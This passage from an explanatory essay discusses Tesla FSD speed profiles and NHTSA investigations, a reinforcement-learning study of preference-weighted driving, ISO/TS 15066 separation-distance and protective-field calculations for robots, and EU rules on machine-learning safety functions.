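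Critics object that Tesla has removed the control that drivers need to meet this responsibility. The scroll button used to set a precise speed offset and now selects a profile. In a July article in Electrek (2026), a Tesla owner argued that a preset mode can't replace the driver's judgement of a particular street, and asked Tesla to "give me back the tool to set it". Until then, the owner planned to use FSD only on highways. Choosing a moderate profile may not be enough to obey the limit. TechRadar reports that another driver got a speeding ticket after the car reached 78 kilometres per hour in a 50 zone in Standard, which is slower than two other profiles. One ticket doesn't show how often this happens.

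Tesla has no plans to restore the maximum speed setting. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called such a setting "an anti pattern" in August 2026 and said the company was working on learning users' implied preferences, Teslarati reported. That would make responsibility harder to assign. If the car inferred that a driver liked to go fast and sped up outside a school, the driver would be held responsible for a choice they had never knowingly made.

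NHTSA agrees that the driver is responsible, but it is also investigating whether Full Self-Driving (FSD) acts so unexpectedly that it prevents the driver from supervising. The investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), opened on October 7, 2025, and covers about 2.88 million cars. It began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic, and some drivers complained that they had no warning. A driver cannot reasonably prevent a manoeuvre that leaves no time to react, even if the law holds them responsible for it.

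NHTSA had 80 reports by December 3, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked how long before the violation the first alert came in each incident and, for crashes, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla had until January 19, 2026 to answer. The letter does not list speeding among the violations. It also does not mention speed profiles, so the answers won't show whether cars in Mad Max break traffic laws more often than cars in Chill unless Tesla volunteers that information.

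In 2026, CBT News still listed the red-light investigation among NHTSA's active ones. In October, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, which relies on Electrek's reporting, describes evidence from three videos and four incidents, none of which involved a crash. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, and the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. Robotaxi passengers don't supervise the car, so Tesla could not blame a driver for its speed.

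A driver on board may still fail to supervise the car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in Fairfield, California, on October 13, 2026, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The California Highway Patrol repeated that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, but holding drivers responsible does not protect people on the road while a driver is asleep.

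### A driving style set by preference weights

Research on preference-conditioned driving has a clearer design, though it remains in simulation. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one network whose driving style changes with four weights, without retraining. After each action, the program records five rewards:

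$$\mathbf{r} = \big(r^{\text{core}},\ r^{\text{aggressive}},\ r^{\text{comfort}},\ r^{\text{speed}},\ r^{\text{efficient}}\big)$$

The user's weights apply only to the last four. The core reward covers progress along the route and penalises collisions, leaving the lane and exceeding the speed limit. Like PROMO's gait terms, it stays outside the user's control. The speed reward is

$$r^{\text{speed}} = 1.75\left(1 - \frac{|v_{\text{target}} - v|}{v_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

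where $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{target}}$ is based on the speed limit. If the target is 50 kilometres per hour, driving at 40 or at 60 earns 1.4, and 50 earns the full 1.75. Putting all the weight on speed therefore asks the car to drive at the target, not as fast as possible. But the core reward only makes collisions and speeding costly, and sets no firm limit on either.

The network receives an image in which each pixel is labeled, for example as road or vehicle, along with the car's motion, the speed limit, the next point on the route, the network's last three actions and the weights. It sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. Training uses random weights, as usual, but also reuses recorded drives with different weights, so the network can learn about several styles from one drive. An extra penalty applies when the critic's predicted values point in a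 different direction from the weights.

Changing the weights changed the driving style as intended. At a T-junction, the car reached 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 with all the weight on comfort. Peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 metres per second squared with the aggressive setting and 0.9 with the comfort setting. Surmann and colleagues then ran 480 drives, varying one weight at a time and drawing the others at random. More weight on speed raised the average speed, more on comfort made the motion smoother, and more on aggressiveness increased acceleration. All these differences were statistically significant.

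The driving was much less convincing. Surmann and colleagues tested ten separately trained networks on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres, with 540 sets of weights for each network. On average, the car completed only 57% of a route. Its driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, was 42%. Some failures may have happened because the car ran out of time, not because it drove badly. Training drives lasted at most 140 seconds. If the tests had the same limit, a car travelling at 2 metres per second would cover only 280 metres, which is less than the shortest route.

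A real car would also have to produce its own image labels. When the researchers gave the network ordinary colour images instead of labelled ones, the driving score fell to 23%. They ignored traffic lights and left tests on real vehicles to future work. They also averaged collisions over all the settings, so the results do not show whether the aggressive style is more dangerous than the comfortable one, which someone would need to know before deciding which styles to offer the public. The preference weights stayed fixed during each drive, as in most tests of preference-conditioned robots.

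### Robots that slow down as people approach

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance between a robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives the smallest permitted distance, called the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

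Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. The distances below for reach and measurement error are assumptions for this example.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
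| $S_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects the person | Assumed | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.05 m |
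| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 2.10 m |

Engineers use a standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system does not measure the person's speed. The person's walking accounts for more of the required distance than the robot's own movement does. If the robot slows to half a metre per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.2 seconds and the required distance falls to 1.58 metres. This saves 0.52 metres, including 0.32 metres because the person has less time to walk. The robot can therefore keep working as somebody approaches, provided it slows down early enough.

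The calculated distance is reliable only if its assumptions are accurate. A person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the robot stopped, which would raise the required distance at full speed to 2.8 metres. Engineers also have to measure the stopping time with the heaviest load the arm will carry. Once they have set these values, neither the operator nor a learned policy can reduce the distance to finish a job sooner.

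Mobile robots apply the same idea with a laser scanner, which usually sweeps a flat area just above the floor. Engineers define a protective field for each range of speeds, and the robot works through these steps continuously:

1. Sensors on the wheels measure the robot's speed, often through two channels so that the safety system can detect a fault.
2. The safety system activates the field for that speed. The field must be longer than the distance the robot needs to stop.
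3. If the scanner detects something in a longer warning field, the robot slows down, and the safety system changes to a shorter protective field.
4. If the scanner detects something in the protective field, the robot brakes to a standstill.

For a robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and has a margin of 0.2 metres, the fields would be:

| Speed | Length of protective field |
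|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.38 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.73 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.25 m |

If a robot approaches a tight turn at 1.5 metres per second, the wall might fall inside its field and make it stop. The robot has to slow down before the turn so that it can use a shorter field that fits the space. Engineers can also shape the fields to follow the robot's path round a bend. A field sized for a dry floor is too short on a wet one, and a scanner near the floor can miss an object that hangs above its beam.

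### The standards and the law on learned safety functions

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers the complete installation and now incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, including those for speed and separation monitoring. ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many mobile robots in warehouses, and sets requirements for detecting people. It excludes areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards. A hospital might therefore use it for a robot that stays in staff corridors, but a robot that crosses a public lobby would need another standard, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

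The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027. It sets special rules for systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must have an independent body assess such a system. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must also allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

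The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A dial that let a dispatcher shorten the robot's protective field to save time would be very hard to reconcile with this requirement.

How the rules apply to a learned selector depends on what it is used for. If the selector chooses between Fast and Careful to save time, and a conventional scanner stops the robot for people whichever is active, the scanner performs the safety function. If the hospital relies on the selector to slow the robot near people, the selector performs a safety function and may need independent assessment. It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving", so lawyers could still dispute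 how the rules apply to it. The regulation does not cover ordinary road cars, which have their own approval rules, so it does not govern which profiles Tesla may offer.

### Choosing how much risk other people bear

A driver who chooses a faster profile gets all the time saved but shares the added risk with people who had no say in the choice. Driving at 60 kilometres per hour instead of 50 saves 12 seconds per kilometre. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 50 stops just short of the pedestrian, while one travelling at 60 hits them at about 39 kilometres per hour. If the driver's preference weights determine which speed the car uses, the driver is deciding how much risk of injury to impose on someone else to save time.

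There are good arguments for leaving drivers some choice. A driver may know that children play on a street where the car's map shows only a speed limit, and can choose to slow down. A driver annoyed by a car that holds up traffic may also switch the system off. These arguments support letting drivers ask for more caution and giving them some flexibility in how the car accelerates or changes lanes. They give much less support to letting drivers choose settings that put pedestrians in more danger.

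Factory rules would not work unchanged on a road. A robot arm can usually stop without endangering anyone, and the people around it are trained. A car at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 28 metres to stop in the example above, and pedestrians on the pavement are often a couple of metres from its path. If the car had to assume that any of them might walk into the road at 1.6 metres per second, it could hardly drive through a town. Road rules instead rely on people mostly staying out of the way, with speed limits to reduce the harm when they don't. A hospital robot that stops for everybody may also make little progress through a crowded corridor.

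Designers can combine the two by letting users choose only within limits they cannot change. In a car, every profile could obey the speed limit near schools, while the driver chose how quickly to accelerate. Tesla already has a broadly similar safeguard, in that automatic emergency braking can intervene and disengage FSD. But emergency braking acts late, whereas a speed cap reduces the danger beforehand. A cap also depends on the car knowing the limit. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reports on a study in which FSD misidentified road signs and exceeded speed limits, so a cap based on signs alone could fail.

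In the hospital, the Fast, Balanced and Careful profiles could all use the same scanner and protective fields, so a dispatcher who chose Fast for an urgent sample could not shorten those fields. The choice would still affect people in the corridor, because someone can walk into a moving robot from the side or step out too close for it to stop. The hospital's managers should therefore set the top speed for each corridor and let the dispatcher choose a profile within that limit.
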